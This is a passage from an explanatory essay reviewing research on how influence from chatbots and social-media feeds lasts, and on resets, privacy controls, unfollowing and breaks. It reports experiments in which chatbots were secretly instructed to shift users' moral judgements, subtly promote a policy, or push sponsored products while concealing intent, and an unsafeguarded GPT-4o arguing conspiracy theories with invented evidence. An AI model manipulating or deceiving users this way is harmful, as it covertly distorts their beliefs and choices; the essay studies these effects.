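*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a similar question. Participants used an AI assistant for ordinary purposes over eight weeks while it subtly promoted one side of a policy proposal. The researchers estimated that this would have changed the vote on the proposal by 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect may be zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. After the final conversations, people who had one openly persuasive conversation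 had shifted 0.31 standard deviations further than those who had used the subtle assistant for eight weeks.

The result eases the worry that a hidden slant builds up unnoticed through daily use. However, the researchers say their choice of model and instructions may explain the small effect, and people could still be more open to a slant on a subject they have no view about than on a political proposal. The result also suggests that studies that follow people after a single conversation start from an unusually large effect, and that everyday use may leave less influence to fade.

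### Moral judgements and habits of mind

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found no fading at all, but in a much smaller study. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and others with a chatbot that avoided the moral question. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated the cases again.

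| Mean immorality rating (1–9) | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chatbot | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The measured effect grew to 134% of its immediate size for leniency and 118% for strictness, although neither increase was statistically significant. The design also makes these figures harder to interpret, because the chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so it always pushed towards the middle. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time, because some were extreme by chance. Averaging the neutral cases wouldn't reveal this, because their high and low ratings would drift in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that additional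 analyses ruled the problem out. But the figures for strictness come from only 26 people, and the effects on how severely participants wanted to punish the offenders were inconsistent.

Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from a chatbot may outlast influence from people, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's views fades within about three days. The British follow-up is a fairer test because it compared the two directly. Only a seventh of the AI's original effect remained, and this was too close to the fraction that remained of the human persuaders' effect to show that opinions acquired from a machine last longer.

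*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested chatbots with different styles of moral reasoning. One reasoned from duties and rules, another from whatever produces the best overall outcome. People who talked to the first leaned more towards rules afterwards. Part of that shift later faded, but they stayed above their starting level. The study found no significant fading among people who talked to the second, but each group had only about 60 people, so it could easily have missed a modest decline.

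People might seek out some of the changes that last. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people in which a reflective conversation with an AI moderately raised intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong, compared with a control group. The full advantage remained after 14 days. On Dworkin's account, a change like this could even support autonomy, because someone who doubts her convictions is better able to examine how she came to hold them.

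*Directional AI Advice* (2026) followed hospital patients' behaviour for longer. Some patients had access to a chatbot around the time of an outpatient visit, through a link that stopped working as soon as the visit ended. Three to six months later, these patients were seeing doctors as often as the others, but the chatbot's effect on the medical tests they received was still visible. One conversation might have changed what they asked their doctors for, but they might equally have kept consulting other AI tools at home, as the study acknowledges. Every long follow-up now has this uncertainty, because researchers can take away their own chatbot but can't stop people from using others. Any lasting effect they measure may therefore include the influence of continued AI use.

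### Why the belief outlives its source

Ohrimenko's test with Gemini showed how a deleted message can survive in the replies that relied on it. Beliefs can survive in a similar way. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with the bad knee that a certain powder protects the joints. She buys it, and when her knee feels better in May, she credits the powder. She recommends it to her sister, who says it helped her too. Then she deletes the chat, which removes the original claim from the system. But she still has the improvement in her knee and her sister's word as evidence, and neither seems to her to have come from a chatbot.

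People don't keep a record of which of their thoughts depended on which, as software can with messages and replies, so the woman can't trace everything that followed from the claim, even if she later learns it was wrong. Psychologists call it continued influence when people keep relying on information after accepting that it was false, and belief perseverance when they keep a belief after the evidence that first produced it has been discredited. A memory reset does less than either kind of correction, because it doesn't tell her that anything was false.

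She would also have trouble picking out the false claims herself. Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked their persuasive conversations and found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of inaccurate claims and listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

An explicit correction can undo an AI's influence on belief, at least in the short term. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. For some of them, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued that the theory was true, sometimes with invented evidence. Their belief rose by 13.6 points from about 55. The researchers then told these participants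 that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below its starting level. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 15.4 after the correction.

On average, the false belief didn't persist. The correction left participants believing the theory less than they had before the first conversation, because it added new arguments against it. Few people would object, since almost all the theories were false, but the correction was a second influence and didn't restore participants' earlier state of mind. If the second conversation had been as one-sided as the first, they couldn't easily have known.

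This kind of correction is also demanding. The researchers had the full transcript, knew which claims were false, and rebutted them within minutes, before anyone had bought a product or persuaded a relative. They measured the result immediately, so we don't know whether belief in the invented evidence returns after a few weeks. There is some reason to expect it wouldn't, since the 2024 debunking conversations took much the same form and their effects lasted. The misleading conversation had also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed and increased people's trust in AI, and rebutting one theory may not undo either change.

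A user who clears her chat history gets none of this help. Clearing it may also make a later correction harder, because the transcript was the only exact record of what the chatbot told her.

### Whether a warning helps

Warning people about the influence in advance may not help much. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this with a shopping chatbot that promoted sponsored products. When the chatbot promoted them freely, about 61% of participants chose a sponsored product. When the researchers warned people beforehand and labelled the products "Sponsored", 55.5% still did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to hide its intention, only 40.7% chose one. As in the eight-week experiment, the chatbot lost much of its effect when it was subtle. This fits with the finding that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying arguments, since it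 is hard to supply many arguments in secret.

People who had followed the chatbot's recommendations valued their purchases at least as highly as people who had chosen without its persuasion. Asking buyers whether they are happy with their choices therefore won't reveal whether a chatbot steered them.

Writing assistants can influence a person less noticeably, by suggesting the next words of a sentence she is writing. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even though the researchers had warned them about the bias. Perhaps someone who accepts a suggestion then reads it as part of her own sentence, which is harder to discount than a stranger's argument. Turning off personalisation wouldn't remove a slant that comes from the model or its instructions.

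The results of the shopping and conspiracy experiments also suggest that a general awareness of bias protects people less than an answer to the specific claim, though the experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. The warning in the shopping experiment told people that the chatbot would try to influence them but did not rebut its arguments. The correction in the conspiracy experiment told people which claims were false and why.

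### Ideas after ChatGPT

The experiments so far concern what people believe, but *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) looked at what people can produce. For a week, 61 students did two creative tasks a day. They had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object, and they also proposed new features for a product. Everyone worked without help on the first and seventh days, and half of the students had ChatGPT on the five days in between. A month later, the students did the list task once more, again without help.

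On the sixth day, lists by students using ChatGPT scored 39.8 for novelty, compared with 14.8 in the control group. On the seventh day, without ChatGPT, their score fell to 17.6, while the control group scored 13.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that the students' creativity returned to its ordinary level.

However, the difference on the seventh day narrowly missed significance, and by then the former ChatGPT users' product ideas were significantly more useful. For the test a month later, the text reports no difference in creativity, but one of the paper's tables shows a significant advantage in novelty for the students who had used ChatGPT. With so few students and so many tests, a few such results could be due to chance. The data show no sign that five days with ChatGPT made students less creative than their peers.

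The students' ideas did become more alike. Liu and colleagues scored the similarity of the answers by meaning, with higher scores for closer answers:

| List of unusual uses | Control group | ChatGPT group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, nobody has ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Days 2–6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Day 7, nobody has ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| A month later | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

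On these figures, about a quarter of the extra similarity remained the day after ChatGPT was withdrawn, and nearly half remained a month later. The increase is odd because nobody in the experiment was still using ChatGPT. The last test used a different object, a sponge, which may simply prompt similar answers from some students. It was also a follow-up survey outside the week of laboratory sessions, and some students may have used ChatGPT for their own work in the meantime.

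The paper reports that the difference after a month was highly statistically significant, but this may overstate the certainty. Each idea is compared with many others, so one student with a very ordinary list can raise the similarity of the whole group. A safer test would compare students rather than individual ideas, but each group had only about thirty students. The finding needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

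If the finding holds, ChatGPT leaves behind an effect that no single user could notice. Each student's list might be as good as it would have been without ChatGPT, and only somebody who read all the lists together would see that they had become more alike. The students may have picked up a pattern from the kind of answer ChatGPT gives to everyone, which is the likely source of the similarity.

### Losing a tool and losing a skill

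Performance fell from 39.8 to 17.6 overnight because the students had lost a tool. Their own ability was still level with that of students who had never had ChatGPT, though a student might well have felt that ChatGPT had made her worse. A fall in performance when an assistant is taken away is therefore not evidence that a skill has been lost. Showing such a loss requires a comparison with people who did the same work unaided for the same period.

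A user can also think she has progressed when an assistant has left her less skilled than she would otherwise have been. Suppose a student scores 50 on a test of planning an essay, and would score 70 after a term of practising on her own. Instead she practises with an assistant, and at the end of the term she scores 60 without it. Her score has risen by 10 points, but it is 10 points lower than if she had practised alone. An experienced worker's score might actually fall, say from 80 to 72 after a year of approving an assistant's drafts, because she has stopped practising the part of the job that the assistant took over.

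Liu and colleagues' experiment can't show whether either of these happens over a longer time, because it lasted only five days and the students weren't learning a subject or practicing a trade. If a skill did decline, clearing the assistant's memory wouldn't make up for the missed practice.

### How much remains

The table compares the follow-ups. A share near 100% means the people who used the AI still differed from the comparison group, or from their own starting point, by about as much as they did on the day they used it.

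| Outcome | Time since the AI was last involved | Share of the effect remaining | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory that a chatbot argued against | 2 months | Nearly all | Fairly strong: a large randomised experiment with independent reproductions, but the original data had errors |
| Support for an American presidential candidate | 1 month | About a third | Good, though the initial effect was only 2 to 4 points |
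| Opinions on British policies | 1 month | 36–42% | Good: a large randomised experiment |
| Opinions on British policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% | Good that something remains, poor on exactly how much |
| Donations to a charity | 4½ months | None detected | Moderate: small sums of money |
| Belief in a false theory, after a detailed correction | Minutes | None: belief fell below its starting level | Good for the immediate effect, silent on later weeks |
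| Moral judgements | 2 weeks | All | Weak: 47 people at follow-up, and a design prone to drift towards the middle |
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | All | Moderate: one experiment with 400 people |
| Distress after a breakup | 1 month | Some, less than after a week | Weak to moderate: an exploratory analysis |
| Medical tests at later visits | 3 to 6 months | Some | Uncertain cause: patients may have used other AI tools |
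| Creative performance | 1 day and 1 month | Little or none | Weak: 61 students |
| Similarity of ideas | 1 month | Nearly half | Weak: 61 students, and an unexplained rise after the first day |

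## Do people use these controls, and does having them change behaviour?

Some of an AI system's influence lasts for weeks or months after exposure ends, so a control helps most if people use it early. Many people don't know these controls exist, and many of those who do don't use them.

### Knowing that a button exists

Alongside their audit of YouTube's buttons, Liu and colleagues surveyed adults in the United States who used the site. They recruited 300 people online, kept the 274 who passed every attention check, and reweighted the answers to match the age and gender mix of YouTube's adult users there. Respondents said whether they had known about each control. Those who had known about a control and had received unwanted recommendations said whether they had used it in response. Those who had used it rated how well it worked.

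| Control | Knew of it | Had used it, among those who knew | Both (the first two columns multiplied) | Average rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" | 94% | 38% | 35% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 46% | 3.4 |
| Removal from watch history | 51% | 54% | 28% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 28% | 4.1 |

In the survey, 44% had not known about "Not interested", the control that did best in the audit, while 82.8% of those who knew about it had used it. The true share who don't know about it may be higher, because people who take paid online surveys are probably more familiar with websites than most, and because the researchers excluded anyone who answered "not sure".

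Users rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", but the audit found the reverse. Perhaps users can easily see that a channel has gone but can hardly tell whether a topic has become rarer.

Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* describes a less satisfied group, 2,757 people who had installed Mozilla's browser extension. Among those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt their recommendations hadn't changed at all, 27.6% felt they had, and 23.0% gave a mixed account. Mozilla assumes many respondents took part because they wanted to express their feelings about YouTube, so these percentages don't describe ordinary users.

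Many of Mozilla's respondents also tried to steer YouTube without using its buttons. They mentioned ignoring or avoiding certain videos 224 times, using the search bar 184 times and opening a new account 73 times. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar tactics among 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. These users quickly skipped some posts and deliberately clicked on others to influence what the system showed them.

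Some of Mozilla's respondents went further and avoided videos they wanted to watch, because they feared that YouTube would then recommend too many similar ones. Personalisation influenced these choices mainly because people knew that YouTube tracks what they watch, rather than through the videos it recommended.

### Menus and defaults

YouTube puts its "Not interested" option in a small three-dot menu, and users have to leave the page they are on to remove a video from their history. When the design organisation Superbloom mapped the controls in 2020, it found a settings page that was presented as a way to choose what users see but had no options for doing so. It also found history menus that led back to pages the user had already visited.

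In Mozilla's experiment, people who saw the one-click button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 among people who had only YouTube's own controls. This difference was not statistically significant, because a few very active users made it too uncertain. When Mozilla excluded everyone who had sent more than 50 pieces of feedback, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference was significant.

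Extra clicks also have a modest effect on choices about cookies. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) gave American volunteers a browser extension that showed them randomly varied cookie banners and carried out their choices where it could. When the banner displayed every option equally, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time in their ordinary browsing. Hiding the "reject" option behind another click cut rejections by 9.4% in ordinary browsing and by 17.8% on sites the researchers had asked people to visit. Changing the order or colour of the options made much less difference. Hidden menus therefore explain part of the low take-up, but many people accept tracking even when refusing is just as easy.

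The default setting seems to matter more. In 2010 the American advertising industry introduced AdChoices, which let people opt out of targeted adverts through a website. Johnson, Shriver and Du found in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020) that only 0.23% of the adverts shown in the United States went to people who had opted out. These people tended to be more technically skilled than others.

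In April 2021, Apple reversed this default by requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) found that the share of American advertising traffic on Apple devices that companies could track fell from 73% to 18%. A software update can hardly have changed people's opinions of tracking that much. Even under the old default, 27% of the traffic was untrackable, far more than AdChoices ever achieved. Some of that traffic came from children, whom apps couldn't track anyway, but more people may also have opted out because Apple's control was a switch on the phone.

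More recent figures for Apple's prompt look higher, partly because they measure something else. The advertising analytics firm Adjust (2026) reports that 38% of users agreed to tracking at the start of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. Its competitor AppsFlyer put the figure at 50% in 2025. Adjust counts only people who allow apps to ask, and AppsFlyer also leaves out children and anyone who has blocked all such requests. Kraft and colleagues measured the share of all traffic. The share of users who can be tracked may be much lower than the consent rate. Hypothetically, if 80% of users let apps ask, apps ask 60% of those, and 38% of the people asked agree, as Adjust reports, companies could track about 18% of all users (0.80 × 0.60 × 0.38).

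The wording of the prompt also affects how many people accept. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed 11,000 American and British adults either the prompt that Apple requires other companies to use or the one it uses for its own personalised adverts. Acceptance was 12.4 percentage points lower with the prompt for other companies, which asks about "tracking".

### Setting a preference once

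Farronato and colleagues found that people spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each cookie banner and visited 53 different websites a week. If every site had a banner, people would spend about six and a half minutes a week on them. Most participants (62.4%) said they would rather choose once, in the browser.

The Global Privacy Control signal already allows this. Amazon's *Additional State-Specific Privacy Disclosures* (2025) reports about 282.4 million advertising opt-out requests in 2024, and W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026) quotes a figure of 349.5 million for 2025. The large majority came from browsers that already had the signal on. One person may send many requests, so these figures don't show what share of customers opted out.

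Many people who ask Amazon to delete their data don't go through with it. Unlike a browser signal, the request requires a second step. In 2024 the company received about 14.9 million requests to close an account and delete its data, and in 9.3 million cases the customer cancelled or never completed the verification. Some of them probably changed their minds about losing the account.

From 2027 California will require every browser to include an opt-out setting, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026). But several American states generally don't allow browsers to send the opt-out signal by default, because under their laws it should reflect a person's own choice, as Zimmeck (2026) explains in *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings*. He argues that whether the signal can be on by default should depend on what users expect,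 since a company that sells privacy-protective software may deceive its customers by leaving it off. Where the signal stays off by default, its use will depend on people finding the setting.

### The right to a feed without profiling

Europeans have a right to a feed without profiling, but that right is almost useless if a platform doesn't save the user's choice. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court over this in 2025. Facebook and Instagram offered such a feed, but switched users back to the algorithmic one when they closed the app or moved to another part of it.

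In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to preserve a user's choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The order came in preliminary proceedings and covered only users in the Netherlands. Meta said it would appeal.

It is unclear how many Europeans choose these feeds. The closest evidence comes from the US, where about a quarter of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using the chronological feed. That is a large share for a feature that isn't the default, perhaps because X puts the two feeds side by side at the top of the screen. Far fewer people would probably use a feed they had to select again every time they opened the app.

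### Who controls a chatbot's memory

There seem to be no public figures on how many people switch off a chatbot's memory. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had directly requested only 4.64% of them. Dash and colleagues found a similar share in a smaller set. Around the same time, OpenAI told users on its help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

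Users can delete a memory or turn the memory feature off, but only after ChatGPT has chosen what to remember, and only if they go and look. Many may be happy for ChatGPT to decide, just as many accept cookies, so a low rate of requests doesn't show that people object.

*Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) documents complaints from other users that the opt-out from training is hard to find. One person reported that a ChatGPT update had switched data sharing back on. These complaints don't show how common the problems are, and they come only from people who know the setting exists. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) notes that others may not know that some chatbots let them opt out of training.

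### False confidence

A person who misunderstands a control may be worse off than one who has never heard of it, because she stops looking for protection. In Farronato and colleagues' study, 52.2% of participants believed that closing a cookie banner meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat closing the banner as acceptance.

In *Users' Activity Logs*, Alashwali (2026) analysed interviews with 30 Google account holders in Saudi Arabia and found that some confused their browser history with the activity log Google keeps in their account. Someone who confuses the two could clear her browser history and believe she had reset her recommendations. Companies have sometimes added to the confusion. Alashwali cites a $392 million settlement that Google agreed to in 2022 over claims that it had misled users about whether location tracking was off.

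Controls can also reassure people who never use them. Alashwali describes an earlier study by Farke and colleagues, in which only 36% of participants had ever visited the page where Google displays their activity. After the researchers showed them the page, participants tended to worry less about data collection and see more benefit in it. Google still held the same data, though participants may have been right to worry less if they had imagined something worse.

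For *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) built a social media feed with settings that were supposed to change what it showed. For some people the settings worked, and for others they had only random effects. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't behave as they expected, they often blamed themselves.

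This placebo effect seems at odds with Mozilla's survey, in which 39.3% felt that YouTube's controls did nothing. But Mozilla's volunteers had reasons to be dissatisfied, and it is much easier to notice a rejected video reappearing the next day than to check the effect of a setting that reorders a whole feed. Either way, users' satisfaction is poor evidence that a reset has worked.

### More control, more disclosure

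Having a control may also change what people reveal. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein asked students personal questions for profiles on a campus website. Students who could explicitly decide whether to publish their answers were more willing to answer sensitive questions and to let others see the answers. In another experiment, students disclosed less when chance determined whether their profile would appear, even though this made publication less likely. In this effect, which researchers call the control paradox, students seemed to respond more to their control over publication than to the risk that strangers would read and use what they had written.

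A field experiment supports part of this. *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls* (Tucker, 2014) examines adverts on a social network that gave users more control over their personal information halfway through the test. Afterwards, users were nearly twice as likely to click on adverts that mentioned details from their profiles, although advertisers were using the same data as before. The experiment measured clicks rather than disclosure, so it isn't a replication. Direct replications of the control paradox and the placebo settings are hard to find, and nobody seems to have tested either effect on chatbot memory.

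The closest evidence comes from people who use chatbots for emotional support. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), one participant wrote that being able to delete records permanently would remove a barrier, "enabling complete and total honesty about sensitive feelings". Others liked memory because it spared them from starting again each time. Participants described what they expected from a chatbot with a given control, so the study can't show how much more they would tell the chatbot.

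More honesty may well make the support better, but it also gives the chatbot more to personalise with, and the conversation can influence the person before she deletes anything. Whether she ends up more exposed depends on how much more she says and how much she later deletes. Suppose a woman would tell a chatbot 20 private things if it had no delete button. With the button she tells it more, and 18% of what she deletes survives, roughly ChatGPT's average leakage in Jarin and colleagues' audit. If she deletes everything, she would have to disclose more than 111 things for the chatbot to retain more than 20. If she deletes only one in ten, disclosing 22 would be enough.

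## Which steps do more than a reset?

A reset changes only the system. Other steps also change what a user keeps seeing, how long she looks at it, or whom she asks for help. Researchers have tried some of these steps on people and others only on scripted accounts.

### Unfollowing a few accounts

Neither TikTok's refresh nor Instagram's reset clears the list of followed accounts, so users have to unfollow accounts themselves. In *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, Rathje and colleagues report two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, in which they paid users of Twitter (now X) to unfollow popular accounts that post strongly partisan content. Compared with a control group, these users' feelings towards the opposing party improved by 23.5%, and the improvement lasted at least six months. They also engaged with more accurate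 news, were more satisfied with their feeds, and engaged with the platform as much as before.

The 23.5% would be about 7 points if the control group rated the other party at 30 out of 100, and more if its rating was higher. For comparison, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment in which a language model moved hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. This changed feelings towards the other party by two points out of 100.

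The psychologist Jay Van Bavel, who worked on the unfollowing study, described it in a television interview by Yang, Young and Vela, *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*. He said participants were paid a few dollars and were free to follow the accounts again after a few weeks, but most chose not to. He said the effect lasted up to 11 months.

Most people never followed the accounts again, so their feeds were still different six months later. The experiment therefore can't separate a changed mind from the continued absence of the accounts, and the effect isn't quite residual in the earlier model's sense. In the model's terms, unfollowing edits S, which then continues to affect P. The user therefore gets a lasting effect while giving up unusually little, a few minutes and whatever she enjoyed about those accounts.

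The main result on unfollowing also concerns hostility between parties. When Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on, opinions about policy and current events changed but hostility didn't. Unfollowing may well affect those opinions too, but the hostility result doesn't show this.

A much larger cut in exposure had no such effect on Facebook and Instagram. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), researchers removed about 70% of the content that consenting users saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Over several months during the election, they found no measurable effect on many outcomes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content. The average user had seen little to begin with, and a source can be inaccurate without stirring up hostility. Perhaps it also matters that Rathje's participants did the unfollowing themselves,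 which could have made them think about whom they listened to or guess what the researchers hoped to find. But on X, removing a few prominent voices seems to matter even when software does it. In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) used an app to hide political leaders' posts, and they report that people became less susceptible to misinformation and shared less from unreliable sources.

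People seldom unfollow accounts without a prompt. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak, in *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders*, tracked about 900,000 followers of some 5,000 Twitter accounts that spread health misinformation. Only 0.52% unfollowed in a given month. At that rate, about 6% would unfollow in a year.

### Watching the other side

A user can also try to retrain a feed by watching videos that contradict the ones it has shown her. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) tested this with scripted accounts in March 2021. Each account watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it. The researchers scored the top ten recommendations beside the videos from −1 (all debunked misinformation) to 1 (all promoted it).

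| Topic | At the start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

The debunking videos significantly improved the recommendations on every topic except the moon landing. On 9/11, the share of recommended videos promoting misinformation had risen from 14% to 43%, and it fell to 13% after the debunking videos. On chemtrails, the flat earth and vaccines, the accounts finished with significantly better recommendations than they had started with, so watching debunking videos trained the feed in a new direction rather than returning it to S₀.

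The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers scored the recommendations shown beside whatever video the account was watching. That was a conspiracy video at the end of the first half and a debunking video at the end of the second. Liu and colleagues inferred that these recommendations depend mostly on the video now playing, so the last video may explain part of a change that seems to come from all forty. Search results are a better test because the accounts kept repeating the same queries. In those results, the debunking videos made a significant difference only for vaccines.

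Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, measured the homepage instead. Their accounts first watched 100 left-wing or 100 right-wing videos. A program trained by trial and error to choose videos that balance a homepage then played up to 100 more. On the left-wing accounts, left-wing videos fell from 51% of the homepage to 37%. The change was smaller on the right-wing accounts, where the share of right-wing videos rose from 45% to 46% after the first 25 extra videos and ended at 42%. Someone with years of viewing history would probably need far more than 100 videos. Neither audit checked whether the change lasted over the following days or weeks, and YouTube may have altered its system in the years since.

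Both audits tested effects on S alone, and for that purpose deleting the history is much less work than watching videos. Tomlein's accounts watched each video for up to half an hour, so the debunking half could take up to 20 hours. The researchers prepared an account for its next run by deleting its whole history, after finding in a small check that nothing carried over. Haroon and colleagues wanted their program to play its videos in the background while the user was away. This would save her time, though they acknowledge that YouTube might regard it as fraudulent use. She also wouldn't see the videos, so they couldn't change her mind.

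When people do follow the other side's media, their views can change. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) exposed people in Türkiye to online news outlets from across the political divide for seven months. Participants used the outlets more, and their views became more moderate, but unevenly. Those assigned to pro-government media developed a lastingly better opinion of the ruling party and were more inclined to vote for it. This step therefore acts on P, and its effects can last, but it takes months of reading. It also adds a new influence without removing the old one. How views change depends on the source, and an outlet from the other side isn't necessarily independent.

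### Changing the habit

Someone who wants less of a feed's influence could also spend less time on it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tested two ways of helping people do this. According to the Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), a later brief by the same economists, the experiment had 1,933 participants and ran in three-week periods. In one period, some participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. Others got a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app, and they usually couldn't override the limit on the spot.

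People who had been paid to use social media less still used it less after the payments ended, which means P had changed. Using less on one day seems to make it easier to use less on the next, and the study suggests that people don't take this into account when they pick up the phone.

The limits worked for as long as people had them, which is weaker evidence of a changed habit because the tool was still restricting their use. But participants weren't paid to use the limits, and The Hamilton Project reports that 89% used them and that they were willing to pay to keep them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, though this figure depends on the assumptions of the economic model they fitted to the results. For someone who spends two hours a day on these apps, it would mean about 37 minutes that she would rather have spent on something else.

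A limit causes her little trouble beyond some irritation in the evening. It also gives the system less to learn from and less time to influence her, but nothing in these results suggests that it reverses opinions she already holds. Even leaving Facebook for weeks had little detectable effect on people's politics.

### Two weeks without an assistant

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to chatbots in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. In their study, 625 American ChatGPT users agreed to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks.

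Those who took the long break became slightly less lonely than the control group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person, with no significant change in how long they worked. Some described asking relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still less lonely than the control group (by 0.16 standard deviations) and reported using AI less. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use didn't differ significantly between the groups. Either people cut their use less than they thought, or the records were too variable to show the difference.

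At this follow-up, people who had taken the long break also felt more competent and more autonomous, although neither difference had been significant when the break ended. The study measured whether people felt autonomous, but didn't test whether they thought what they would have thought without AI. About 30% of the original participants had dropped out by the follow-up, and the control group had lost more people than the break group by the end of the break.

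A break changes the person and, for a while, her surroundings, because other people take over part of the assistant's role. It leaves S as it was, so a user who returns finds the same chats and memories unless she has deleted them. It is also harder on the user than any other step here. Participants earned $80 for completing the two weeks, and the study admitted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which would exclude those who need AI most. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of 11 dependent users in South Korea, the researchers told participants in advance that they could quit, in case going without AI was too stressful.

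### Trying first

A less costly rule is to attempt a task before consulting the assistant. Two recent experiments make this sound sensible, though neither tested it.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems, and about half, chosen at random, could use GPT-5, which had been given the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had had access to GPT-5 did worse on these and were less persistent. They could get a solution just by typing "answer?", so many may have practiced much less than the control group. Trying each problem before asking for help would restore some of that practice.

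*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a game scored by how many of the 64 discs a player held at the end. Players with AI help averaged 27.3 discs, against 21.5 for players without it, but they had no reliable advantage in the rounds they played unaided. Those who did best with help tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). How people talked to the AI was related to how well they later played without it, so a different way of using it might help. The assisted players also rated their own unaided success more highly than the comparison group rated theirs, so testing people without AI is a better way to judge their ability than asking how competent they feel.

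### One case, step by step

Suppose a man watches Instagram every evening and often discusses the news with ChatGPT. A year ago he mildly supported a plan to close his city centre to cars. Now he is firmly against it, and he suspects that videos about failing shops and a few long chats had a lot to do with that. He could take six steps, in this order:

| Step | What it changes | What it rests on |
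|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the chats about the plan | Nothing yet | Inference |
| 2. Switch off memory, then delete the chats and saved facts | S | Experiments showing that memory makes some models more agreeable, and an audit showing that deletion can be slow or incomplete |
| 3. Unfollow the accounts that campaign on the issue | S, and through it P | Field experiments on X about hostility between parties; inference for Instagram and a local plan |
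| 4. Reset the feed | S | Meta's description of the button; inference about how long it lasts |
| 5. Check the claims against independent sources | P | Experiments with detailed corrections and assigned news outlets; inference that he can do this for himself |
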